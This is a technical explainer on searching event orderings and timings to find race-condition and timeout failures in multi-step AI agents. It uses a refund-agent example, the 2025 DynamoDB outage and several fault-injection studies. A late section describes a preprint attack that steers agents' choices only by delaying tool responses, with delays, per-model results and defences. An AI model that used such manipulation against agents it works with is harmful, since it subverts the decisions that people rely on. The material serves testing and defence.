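# Searching event orderings and timings for unforeseen failures in multi-step AI agents

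## Accidents that depend on the order and timing of events

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through software tools, together with the program that runs it. An agent may read a customer's record, wait for a manager's approval and then issue a payment. Meanwhile, the customer may change their mind, another program may edit the same record, or a permission may expire. The order of these events rarely matters, but when it does, an agent whose every step looks correct can pay the same person twice or act on an expired permission. Finding such accidents in advance means deliberately varying the order and timing of events. The methods come largely from older fields, including nuclear risk assessment and the testing of parallel programs.

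Cloud computing had accidents of this kind long before anyone built AI agents, and one from 2025 has unusually good documentation.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Many online services depend on DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs that tried to connect to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains DNS records, the directory entries that translate a service's name into network addresses. This software consisted of conventional automated programs, with no AI agents, and each program followed its own rules throughout.

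A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. It periodically writes a new plan that assigns load balancers to each of the service's endpoints, the addresses customers connect to. Three programs called Enactors apply the plans. They run independently in separate zones for resilience, so two of them may be applying different plans at once. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one in force. When it finishes, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it applied.

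The failure took this course:

1. One Enactor began applying a plan, ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing newer plans, many generations of them.
3. A second Enactor took up one of the newer plans and moved quickly through all the endpoints.
4. The second Enactor finished and started its clean-up. At the same time the first Enactor reached the regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check dated from before the delays and no longer held.
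5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. That plan was now the live one, so every network address for the regional endpoint disappeared with it.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS records as the cause by 12:38 AM and restored them by 2:25 AM. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as outdated copies of the directory entry expired.

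If the first Enactor had written its old plan slightly earlier, before the second Enactor reached the same endpoint, the newer plan would have replaced the old one and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that was no longer in use. Programmers call a fault like this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several concurrent processes acts first. AWS describes the interaction between the two Enactors as unlikely. The delay triggered the fault and also made the clean-up more certain to treat the old plan as obsolete, since more new plans appeared the longer the first Enactor was stuck.

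A different kind of failure followed the repair, in which nothing happened in the wrong order but the work took longer than its time limit allowed. EC2, the company's service for renting virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine, which a management program renews by checking in every few minutes. During the outage the check-ins failed and leases ran out. Once DynamoDB was back, the program tried to establish leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many machines that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 AM they throttled the incoming work and restarted selected hosts, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

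AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also announced a new test suite for lease recovery, to add to earlier tests that had focused on scale.

### Agents and the events around them

An agent faces the same two hazards, a harmful order and a harmful duration, wherever it shares records with anyone else. We use three terms to describe them. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, such as reading a record or issuing a payment. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first input to the final state. An external event is anything that happens during the episode that the agent does not initiate, such as a user's message, another agent's edit or an expiring permission.

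An ordering is the sequence in which the agent's steps and the external events occur, regardless of the gaps between them. A timing is the set of exact times at which they occur. Each timing fixes one ordering, but many timings share the same ordering and can end differently, because whether a time limit runs out depends on the exact times. The Enactors failed because of their ordering, while the lease recovery failed because of its timing. With faster renewals, the same events in the same order would have led to a successful recovery.

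The longer an agent works unwatched, the more time there is for external events to occur during an episode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of these stretches of work and new users about 5%. In a sample of interruptions that Claude sorted by reason, 5% changed the task's requirements midway, which to the agent is an external event at an arbitrary moment.

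OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents as able to operate independently "for minutes or hours". The underlying research paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. It found that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours for the day, which is possible only because these employees run several agents at once. Both totals combine many separate stretches of work, so neither is the length of one unattended run. Use outside OpenAI was considerably lower.

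Running agents in parallel probably matters more for accidents of order than running them for many hours. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more concurrent agents at some point each week. When two of those agents work on the same files or account, each agent's actions are external events for the other.

### A refund with seven events

A small example is enough to show how quickly the possibilities multiply. An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and the agent takes four steps, always in this order:

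- A1: it reads the order.
- A2: it obtains approval for the refund.
- A3: it pays.
- A4: it confirms the refund to the customer.

Three external events can fall anywhere among these steps:

- E1: the customer withdraws the request.
- E2: a second agent credits the same order, unless the order already shows a refund.
- E3: the approval expires.

The agent's four steps (A1 to A4) and the three external events (E1 to E3) can occur in 7! = 5,040 orders. Only one in 4! = 24 of these keeps the agent's steps in their proper order, which leaves 5,040/24 = 210.

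The count includes orderings in which E3 comes before A2. These make sense if approval is available only during a limited window, which can close before the agent asks. If an approval cannot lapse before someone grants it, 126 orderings remain.

Even a modest episode with 20 agent steps and 5 external events has 25!/20! = 6,375,600 possible orderings. A computer can test 210 orderings one by one in an afternoon, but testing six million with a language model in the loop is so expensive that nobody would do it without first working out which orderings can be treated as equivalent.

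A failure condition is a checkable statement of what counts as a bad outcome, and it determines which of the 210 orderings, if any, end badly. Here, the condition can be that the order has received more than one refund. A failure sequence is an ordered set of events that leads to a failure condition. One example is A1, E2, A3, in which the first agent reads that the order has no refund, the second agent credits the order, and the first agent then pays a refund based on its outdated reading. The Enactor made the same mistake of acting on an earlier check.

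Three assumptions make the result definite. The first agent does not read the order again after A1. The payment software pays whatever it receives a request for, without looking for earlier refunds, withdrawals or expired approvals. The second agent looks at the order and credits it in a single indivisible step. The position of E2 then decides the outcome on its own:

| Where E2 falls | Orderings | Outcome |
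|---|---|---|
| Before A1 | 42 | The first agent reads an order that already shows a credit, and should stop |
| Between A1 and A2 | 42 | Double payment |
| Between A2 and A3 | 42 | Double payment |
| Between A3 and A4 | 42 | The second agent's software finds the payment and adds no credit |
| After A4 | 42 | The second agent's software finds the payment and adds no credit |

Double payment therefore occurs in 84 of the 210 orderings, or 40%. Other failures occur in different sets of orderings. For example, a payment on an expired approval requires E3 to fall between A2 and A3, which happens in 42 orderings.

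The table describes what the events allow if the agent is perfectly consistent, but a language model usually behaves with some randomness. The "should" in the first row is therefore not guaranteed. A conventional program that finds a credit on the order will do the same thing every time, while a language model may stop in most episodes and pay anyway in a few.

### Why a scripted test checks one ordering

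The usual test for such an agent is a script that creates an order, starts the agent, delivers the customer's withdrawal just after the approval, and compares the final state of the order with the correct one. Whoever writes the script chooses when the withdrawal arrives, and usually leaves out the second agent and the expiry. Even a script that includes all three events tests only one of the 210 orderings. Running it a thousand times shows how much the agent's choices vary under that ordering, but does not test the other 209.

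Adding more test scripts helps less than one might expect, because people write tests for the sequences they have thought of, and designers tend to have already guarded against those. The Enactor, for example, had a guard against old plans, and that guard would have worked in a test where every Enactor ran at its normal speed.

Many test environments unintentionally remove the problem because the simulated world stands still while the model is thinking. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment from September 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played through the puzzle game on its own. It took 3,336 tool calls, and the recordings add up to about 24 hours. The game stayed paused while the model worked out each move. That suits a puzzle game, and the enthusiast did not offer the experiment as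 a benchmark. But a shop's order database keeps running while an agent thinks, so a second agent can change it during those seconds.

A long episode in the same experiment can reach 3,336 steps. If five external events could each occur at any of those steps, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ orderings, and handwritten scripts could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

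Paying twice occurs in 84 of the 210 orderings, or 40%, but its probability may differ because the orderings are not equally likely in practice.

Suppose the gap between A1 and A3 lasts 4 seconds, and the second agent handles the order once a day, at a time unrelated to the first agent's work. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance that E2 falls in the gap is 4/86,400, or 1 in 21,600. The share of orderings overstates the frequency by a factor of 8,640.

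Both numbers are correct, but they serve different purposes. To find the failure, a tester needs only one run in which it happens, and may force events into an order that would hardly ever arise in practice. A tester who picks orderings at random, each with equal probability, has a 92% chance of hitting the double payment within five attempts. To estimate how often the failure happens, the tester has to reproduce the real distribution of event times, and then most runs will not produce the failure.

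The standard way to make such an estimate is Monte Carlo sampling, which takes the fraction of many random runs with a given outcome as that outcome's probability. For the refund, each run places E2 at a random moment of the day and checks for a double payment. A thousand runs have about a 4.5% chance of containing even one failure. Raising that chance to 63% takes 21,600 runs, and a single failure would still be too little data for a reliable estimate. Each run also requires a full set of model calls, so it often makes sense to find the failure first, by artificial means, and estimate its frequency afterwards.

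An event tree, the older tool for this second job, is a diagram that branches at each event into its possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, where the tree began with an event such as a loss of coolant and branched on whether each safety system worked or failed. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. In the refund example, the first branch could be whether E2 falls in the gap, which has a probability of 1 in 21,600. If the shop added payment software that caught nine in ten duplicate refunds, a second branch would give the duplicate a 1 in 10 chance of going through, and the path to a double payment would have a probability of 1 in 216,000.

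The tree cannot reveal that E2 belongs in the gap, because the analyst has to know that already to draw the branch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* criticizes traditional trees in general because the analyst sets the order of events beforehand and the effects of timing do not appear explicitly. In a dynamic event tree, a running simulation generates the branches instead. Jackson and colleagues doubt more broadly that classical risk assessment suits language models in open-ended settings, because it assumes that people can identify the ways of failing in advance. This doubt applies less strongly to the refund agent than to the societal risks they mainly have in mind, since the agent has four steps and a short list of outside events, although someone still has to write that list.

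The estimate is also much more sensitive to assumptions than the search, which finds 84 failing orderings in all of the following cases. If A2 requires a human supervisor who takes ten minutes to answer, the gap grows from 4 seconds to a little over 600, and the chance of a double payment rises from 1 in 21,600 to about 1 in 143. The assumption that E2 comes at an unrelated moment is even weaker, because one message from an impatient customer might set off both agents. If the second agent then credits the order at a random moment in the minute after A1, and the gap is back to 4 seconds, the chance is 1 in 15. Volume also matters, since at the original rate a shop with 21,600 such orders a day should expect one double payment daily.

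## Listing the events, their timing and the failures to look for

A search can vary only the events on its list, so testers make the list before running any simulation. The preparation has four steps: drawing the boundary of the system under test, listing the events that can cross it, giving each event a timing distribution, and writing the failure conditions. Testers usually repeat the steps, because writing a failure condition often makes them think of an event they hadn't listed.

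### Drawing the boundary

The tester runs everything inside the boundary for real and simulates everything outside it. For the refund agent, the language model, its instructions and the program that runs the model belong inside. The order database, the approval service, the payment service, the customer and the second agent belong outside.

So far each of the agent's four steps has counted as one event, but the payment step, A3, needs three: the agent sends the request, the payment takes effect, and the response arrives. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a tool call looks like a single operation to the caller, while the provider runs its own workflow to carry it out. If something in that workflow times out, the caller cannot tell whether the action happened.

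Splitting A3 alone raises the number of orderings from 210 to 9!/6! = 504, and splitting all four steps raises it to 15!/12! = 2,730. For a call that only reads, listing one moment is usually enough: when the database looks up the record.

### A working list of events

Eight kinds of event cover most of what can cross the boundary of an agent like this one:

- A late response: the payment service answers after 40 seconds, but the agent's program gave up after 30.
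- A response lost after the action took effect: the customer has the money, and the agent sees only an error.
- Duplicate delivery: the same refund request reaches the agent twice, or the same instruction reaches the payment service twice.
- A concurrent edit: the second agent credits the order (E2).
- A user interruption: the customer withdraws the request (E1) or changes the amount.
- An expiring credential: the approval lapses (E3), or the agent's login does.
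- A scheduled job: a nightly program closes all refund cases that are still open.
- A restart: the agent's program crashes just after paying and resumes from a saved state that predates the payment.

Whether a duplicate does any harm depends on the tool. A tool is idempotent if repeating a call has no further effect, and the tester needs to know this for every tool that changes something. Documentation often doesn't help. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and tools. MCP lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, but nothing enforces the mark, and 26% of the tools had no marks at all. Excluding one publisher, which uses a uniform template and accounts for 45% of the tools, raises the unmarked share to 47%. The reliable method is to send the same request twice to a test copy of the tool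 and check whether the second request had any further effect.

### What the published fault lists cover

Several research groups have drawn up lists for fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and observing how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that testers can rarely wait for faults to occur naturally, because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe.

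AgentChaos, a software package from 2026, alters the language model's responses before they reach the agent's program. It can introduce six types of fault: errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled text and wrong formats. Each can affect either the text or the tool call in a response, and can occur once, at every call, at 30% of calls or at the first three calls. That makes 48 configurations, and another 17 combine faults or vary their position.

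*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) disturbs the tools instead, with timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses, changed data formats and stale data. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 faults for teams of agents. Most corrupt content, for example by inserting invented facts or contradictory instructions. Only three affect how messages are delivered: returning a message to its sender, sending many copies, and sending it to unrelated agents.

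Trofimov and Novikov list eight patterns of harmful outcomes, so their catalogue is closer to a set of failure conditions. They ran no agents to see how often each pattern occurs. Three of the patterns arise when the agent doesn't know whether a call succeeded. If the refund agent's payment request times out, the agent could retry and pay twice, confirm a refund that was never sent, or try to reverse a payment that never happened.

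Against the working list, the four compare as follows:

| Event | AgentChaos | Gupta | Jia and colleagues | Trofimov and Novikov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late response | Yes, from the model | Timeout errors | No | As an unknown outcome |
| Response lost after the action | No | Truncated responses only | No | Yes |
| Duplicate delivery | An old model response, repeated | No | Repeated messages between agents | As a repeated effect |
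| Concurrent edit | No | Stale data, with no second writer | No | Yes |
| User interruption | No | A correction inside the task text | No | Effects that survive a cancelled task |
| Expiring credential | A key that fails at every call | No | No | No |
| Scheduled job | No | No | No | Only as another writer |
| Restart | No | No | Lost conversation history only | Crashes as a cause of unknown outcomes |

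The three experimental lists alter what an agent receives, but they all leave out changes that happen in the outside world independently of the agent while it works, such as a credential expiring or someone else writing to the same record. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes another tool for injecting faults between agents, models and tools, and it also leaves coordination faults to future work.

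Trofimov and Novikov cover competing writers. The double refund fits their pattern of conflicting effects, because neither agent has seen the other's action and the result depends on which agent acts first. But they exclude errors in reading, such as the outdated record that misled the first agent, as well as planning mistakes, security violations and workflows that never finish.

### What the fault experiments found

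The documentation for AgentChaos 0.1.0 reports tests covering five agent systems, four language models and seven sets of coding, mathematics and knowledge problems. The tests measured the average drop in pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, across the fault configurations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder, which passes work from planner to coder to debugger in a fixed order, lost between 34 and 49 percentage points, depending on the problem set. Three systems whose agents debate or revise each other's work lost between 7 and 25 points. The fifth system lost under one point, but on a different problem set from the others.

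The damage from a fault depended heavily on where it occurred. In pipeline systems like MapCoder, a single early fault lowered pass@1 by up to 84 points, which is direct evidence that testers should try the same fault at several steps. Obvious faults did less damage than quiet ones, because the systems detected errors and timeouts and tried again, but accepted truncated responses as complete. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar difference when it altered tool responses. Averaged over five agent configurations, agents passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

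In AgentChaos's figures, MapCoder was the most fragile system under all four models, but the debate system MAD was the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. These results only partly support the documentation's further claim that the systems rank identically under every model and that architecture therefore determines robustness.

Gupta tested two models and two agent designs in 1,280 episodes, covering 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online retail. The designs were ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and Reflexion, which also has the agent review its own failures. Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Injecting faults lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion.

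Gupta also tested fault types separately, with 80 episodes per type. One episode failed with timeouts alone (98.75% success) and five failed with rate limits alone (93.75% success). Gupta concluded that rate limits do the most damage, but these are too few failures to rank the fault types.

The good result for timeouts has a more serious weakness. When ReliabilityBench injects a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always the right response. A real payment service may have made the payment before the connection failed. An agent that simply retries would do well on the benchmark, but in real use it would pay some customers twice.

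Jia and colleagues tested three multi-agent systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and measured how many previously solved tasks each system could still solve under each fault. Of the three, only MetaGPT, which writes software, has a messaging module. It still solved more than 93% of those tasks under the three message-delivery faults, but none when the researchers told its agents to trust one another unconditionally and then inserted errors. It withstood the delivery faults because conventional code removes duplicates and detects loops before any agent sees them. A test of duplicate delivery is therefore informative only if the copies get past such code, which the tester should check first.

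### Fitting times to the events

The timing of some events is fixed, so the tester doesn't need statistics to estimate it. An approval that lasts 15 minutes expires 15 minutes after someone grants it, and a nightly job starts at the hour set in its configuration file. For events that follow another event, such as a response after a request or a withdrawal after an order, the tester uses the logs to measure the delay between the two.

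For response times, the log should give a start, an end and an outcome for every call, separately for each tool and for busy and quiet periods. The tester then chooses a family of curves and looks for the member that makes the logged times most probable. Calls that the program abandoned need special treatment. If it gave up after *c* seconds, the log shows only that the response would have taken longer than that. With *f* as the probability density and *F*(*t*) as the chance of a response within *t* seconds, the quantity to maximize is

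*L* = ∏ *f*(*tᵢ*) × ∏ [1 − *F*(*cⱼ*)]

where the first product runs over completed calls and the second over abandoned ones. An analyst who drops the abandoned calls removes exactly the ones that cause timeouts.

The choice of curve matters most in the tail, where there is least data. Suppose half of all payment responses arrive within one second, and the agent's program stops waiting after 30 seconds. 95% of responses arrive within 4.3 seconds under an exponential curve and within 5.2 seconds under a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 1). The two curves look similar on a chart, but the chance of a response taking more than 30 seconds is about 1 in a billion under the exponential curve and 1 in 3,000 under the lognormal.

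A log of 1,000 calls has only a 28% chance of containing at least one such delay, so the data may not be enough to tell which curve is right. In that case, the tester should run the estimate with both curves and report the range. This uncertainty hardly matters for finding failures, because the tester can force a response to take 40 seconds.

Records can also help identify which faults deserve attention. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 MCP software repositories and distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. Incident reports are a reasonable guide to what goes wrong, but they probably overrepresent faults that annoy people enough to report them, and they do not count successful calls.

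### Delays with a shared cause

Even with the right delay curve for every tool, a simulation can greatly underestimate the probability of a failure if it draws each delay independently. Suppose the order database, the approval service and the payment service each respond late in 1% of calls, and some failure requires all three to be late in the same episode. Independent draws give that failure a probability of 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

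Now suppose that half of the late responses come from outages that slow all three services at once. Each service is still late 1% of the time, so a separate report on each would look the same as before. But an outage is in progress 0.5% of the time, so the probability that all three are late is now about 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times higher than before. The DynamoDB outage was a shared cause of this kind for every program that relied on the database.

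The remedy is for the simulation to draw the shared cause first, which means drawing whether an outage occurs, when it starts and how long it lasts. It then draws each tool's delay from one curve for normal operation or another for outages. To fit this model, the tester has to line up the logs of all tools on one clock and look for periods when several were slow together. Nuclear risk analysts use a simple version called the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the similar components. In the example above, β is one half.

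ReliabilityBench injects faults at random, independently for each tool call. Its medium setting makes 17.5% of calls fail, so a retry succeeds 82.5% of the time, whereas in a real outage it would usually fail too. One AgentChaos setting is closer to a real outage because the first three calls fail, but the failures always start at the first call and affect only the model.

Faults and external events can also share a cause. During an outage, the refund takes longer, impatient customers withdraw their requests or complain, and a complaint may trigger the second agent. The delay widens the gap between A1 and A3 just as E2 becomes more likely.

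### Deciding what counts as a failure

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends documenting acceptance criteria for every fault scenario, covering the expected fallback, the acceptable degradation and the recovery time. For failures caused by the order or timing of events, the criteria also have to specify where the evidence comes from. The two main options are the final state of the outside systems and a language model's judgement of the transcript.

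A final-state check queries the order database and the payment service after the episode and applies a fixed rule. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time, so its errors come mainly from what the rule omits. ReliabilityBench uses such rules, and its sample rule for a flight booking requires a confirmed reservation on the cheapest flight in the right passenger's name. An agent that also booked a second flight by mistake would pass. A check can also run too early, while a payment is still pending.

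Some failures leave no trace in the final state. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's patterns, an agent gets no confirmation that an invoice payment went through, so it issues a refund to be safe. If the payment did go through, the books balance, even though the agent risked giving the company's money away. Catching such failures requires a timestamped record of every outside effect, kept separate from the agent's transcript, as in experiments on interrupted tool actions.

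A model that reads the transcript can judge things that no database records, such as whether the agent's confirmation misled the customer. But a transcript contains only what the agent saw. If a first payment went through but the response was lost, the transcript shows an error followed by one successful payment, so even a perfect reader would miss the duplicate.

Another problem for judges is that false alarms can far outnumber real failures when failures are rare. At the original rate of one double payment in 21,600 episodes, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good episodes would raise about 216 false alarms for each real failure. Published agreement figures, even high ones, don't give the false-alarm rate for failures this rare. For example, Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 label how agents coped with faults, and its labels agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect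 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

For the refund agent, records can decide all three of the most important conditions. The last column gives the number of orderings, out of the original 210, in which the events allow each failure:

| Failure condition | Evidence | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
| One hour after the episode, more than one payment or credit exists for the same refund request | Payment and credit records | 84 |
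| A payment took effect after its approval had expired | Time of payment and expiry time of the approval | 42 |
| A payment took effect after the shop had logged the customer's withdrawal | Time of payment and time of withdrawal | 126 |

The wording settles several doubtful cases. "The same refund request" prevents a false alarm when a customer returns two items from one order. The hour leaves time for pending payments to complete. "Took effect" means an agent can send its request before the approval expires and still violate the second condition if the payment service is slow. The shop might prefer to use the time the request was sent, but it has to choose before the runs begin. In the third row, 126 is an upper limit, because an agent that learns of the withdrawal in time may stop.

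### Scenarios and likelihoods in AI risk assessment

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) approach the same tasks but draw a much wider boundary that includes society and the natural environment. Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe accidents are by analysing the paths that lead to them. Their version gives assessors a taxonomy of hazards with four top-level categories: a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it can affect.

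Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. They include harm from the agent competently doing something unwanted, as well as from doing a wanted task badly. They then trace, step by step, how that aspect could affect people or institutions.

For each scenario, the assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, guided by reference tables, and record their evidence and assumptions. The bands are typically a factor of ten wide because advanced AI has no long record of failures from which to calculate exact probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail on each pathway so that they can cover more pathways. That is sensible for societal risks, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement when the likelihood depends on timing in seconds or minutes.

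The refund agent's original chance of a double payment is in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It rises two bands if a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve, and three if a customer message triggers both agents. An assessor working from a written description could easily miss either detail. A simulation would estimate the probability for this part of the pathway and show which assumptions change it most.

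Wisakanto and colleagues raise another difficulty: AI systems can create failure paths that no standard event diagram contains. Simulation could also help here, because some of these paths can appear during a run if the simulation includes the real agent. For instance, after two timeouts the agent might issue store credit through a different tool, a branch that no analyst had drawn. The simulation does not cover the later parts of a pathway, such as how customers respond to a series of wrong payments, so analysts still have to use judgement to estimate the likelihoods there.

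## Checking whether order and timing change what the agent does

A full search takes a lot of resources, so it helps to first run a small screening test of whether the agent's decisions depend on the order in which information arrives. The tester gives the agent the same information in several orders, repeats each order many times, and checks whether the outcomes differ more between orders than between repeated runs of the same order.

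If order and timing change what the agent does, the search has to vary the order in which responses arrive. Otherwise, the tester can give those orders a lower priority. Accidents like the double payment need a separate check in either case.

### Running the test

Suppose the refund agent requests the order record, the shop's refund policy and the customer's recent messages all at once, before seeking approval. The three responses can arrive in 3! = 6 orders. The tester records each response once and feeds the stored copies to the agent in each arrival order. Timestamps inside the responses must stay the same, or the content would change along with the arrival order.

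For each run, the tester records an outcome that a program can check, such as whether the agent goes on to pay. The wording of an answer is a poor choice because it can vary even when the decision stays the same. The tester should also shuffle the runs so that different event orders are mixed together, since a change in the provider's service during the day could otherwise affect one order more than the rest.

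The comparison is fair only if the right decision is the same in every order. An agent should act differently when a customer withdraws a request before the payment than when the customer withdraws it afterwards, so a difference in that case is not a fault.

The test also needs tasks on which the outcome can change noticeably. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of order effects in models that handle text and images, includes a set of dialogue tasks on which accuracy was only 0.7% even when the order stayed the same. A model that nearly always fails can't fail noticeably more often in another order, so the tester can't learn anything from the comparison.

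### How many runs each order needs

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. If the agent pays in a fraction *p₁* of runs under one order and *p₂* under another, each order needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure the run-to-run noise.

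The formula gives 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09 = 28.7, so telling 10% from 40% takes 29 runs per order. Testing all six orders then takes 174 runs of a short part of an episode. Telling 10% from 20% takes 196 runs per order. With only 10 runs per order, a tester would miss even the difference between 10% and 40% more than half the time.

This formula applies to two orders chosen in advance. A tester who compares each of the other five orders with the usual one has five chances of a false alarm, so keeping the overall risk at 5% takes 43 runs instead of 29.

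Comparing the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results is worse. If the agent paid in 25% of runs whatever the order, and the tester ran each of the six orders 30 times, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 20 percentage points on average. To guard against this, the tester can shuffle the order labels among the 180 results a few thousand times and count how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

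Even a well-run test of this size detects only large effects. If one order makes the agent fail in 1% of runs, 30 runs have a 26% chance of including at least one failure.

### An attack that only delays responses

The most direct evidence that arrival order can change an agent's decision comes from *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, September 2026), a small preprint. The attacker in the study could delay tool responses but could not change, add or remove any. The agent had to choose a cloud-backup provider in one task and a shipping partner in the other. Each task had three tool responses and three candidates, and the attacker wanted the agent to choose candidate A.

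In the backup task, the responses normally arrived in the order reliability, risk, cost. Delaying the reliability response by 136 milliseconds put it last. In the shipping task, a delay of 66 milliseconds swapped the first two responses, which covered delivery and claims. The model received one response at a time and could revise a provisional choice after each. The model's instructions were to use all the evidence together and not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance.

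The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose A. The last column comes from a separate series in which Vashagh ran the usual order again.

| Model | Task | Usual order (30 runs) | Delayed order (30 runs) | Usual order again (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Backup | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shipping | 10% | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Backup | 100% | 6.7% | 100% |
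| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Shipping | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Backup | 6.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Shipping | 13.3% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Backup | 46.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shipping | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the backup task, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 to 25 runs out of 30, a change far larger than run-to-run noise. Gemini's results shifted even more, in the opposite direction. Vashagh found the delayed orders by testing GPT-5.6 Sol and then used them unchanged on the other models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's results show what a deliberately chosen order can do. An attacker who reused that order against Gemini would have caused the opposite of the intended effect.

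DeepSeek's changes are too small to interpret. In the shipping task, it chose A in 4 of 30 runs with the usual order and in 5 of 15 repeat runs with the same order. That difference of 20 percentage points is three times the change that followed the delay, even though the order stayed the same. Thirty runs per order are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, so these results do not show that DeepSeek is insensitive to order.

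Reordering more responses did not consistently have a larger effect. In the series of 15 runs, swapping one pair of responses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 86.7% in the shipping task, while reversing the order of two pairs raised it only to 60%. A tester who tries only the most scrambled order to save runs could therefore miss a larger effect.

One possible explanation is that the model makes a provisional choice early and then sticks to it. To test this, Vashagh put all three responses into a single model call, so that nothing carried over between them and only their order in the text changed. With 10 runs per order, the rate in the backup task still rose from 10% to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0% to 50% for DeepSeek and from 0% to 100% for Claude. Gemini chose A every time in both orders, so its large reversal depended on receiving the responses one by one. The changes in the shipping task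 were too small to distinguish from noise with so few runs: GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0% to 20%, DeepSeek from 0% to 10% and Gemini from 60% to 90%, while Claude stayed at 0%.

Another control presented all the responses together in one fixed order, again with 10 runs per task. Gemini always chose A and Claude never did. GPT-5.6 Sol chose A in two shipping runs and DeepSeek in one, but neither chose it in any backup run. Claude had chosen A in 14 of 30 backup runs when the responses came one at a time in their usual order, so delivering the evidence piece by piece apparently changed its decision even without a delay.

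The study's main weakness is its small scale. It used two constructed tasks with three responses each, and no real network or production system. It also measures changes in the agent's decision without scoring any candidate as correct. A delay of 66 milliseconds can matter only if the agent's program passes each response to the model separately, and many programs do not.

Related evidence comes from models that were not acting as agents. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process in one prompt and found that every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst order patterns. This gap was larger than the variation from choosing different items. The patterns deliberately placed items with particular labels at particular positions, so ordinary shuffling may well produce smaller gaps.

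### Two defences against reordering

Vashagh also tested two defences. The simpler one, a barrier, waits until all the responses have arrived and then presents them together in a fixed order. Over 15 runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose A. DeepSeek chose it in 20% of backup runs and 26.7% of shipping runs, and Gemini chose it in every backup and shipping run.

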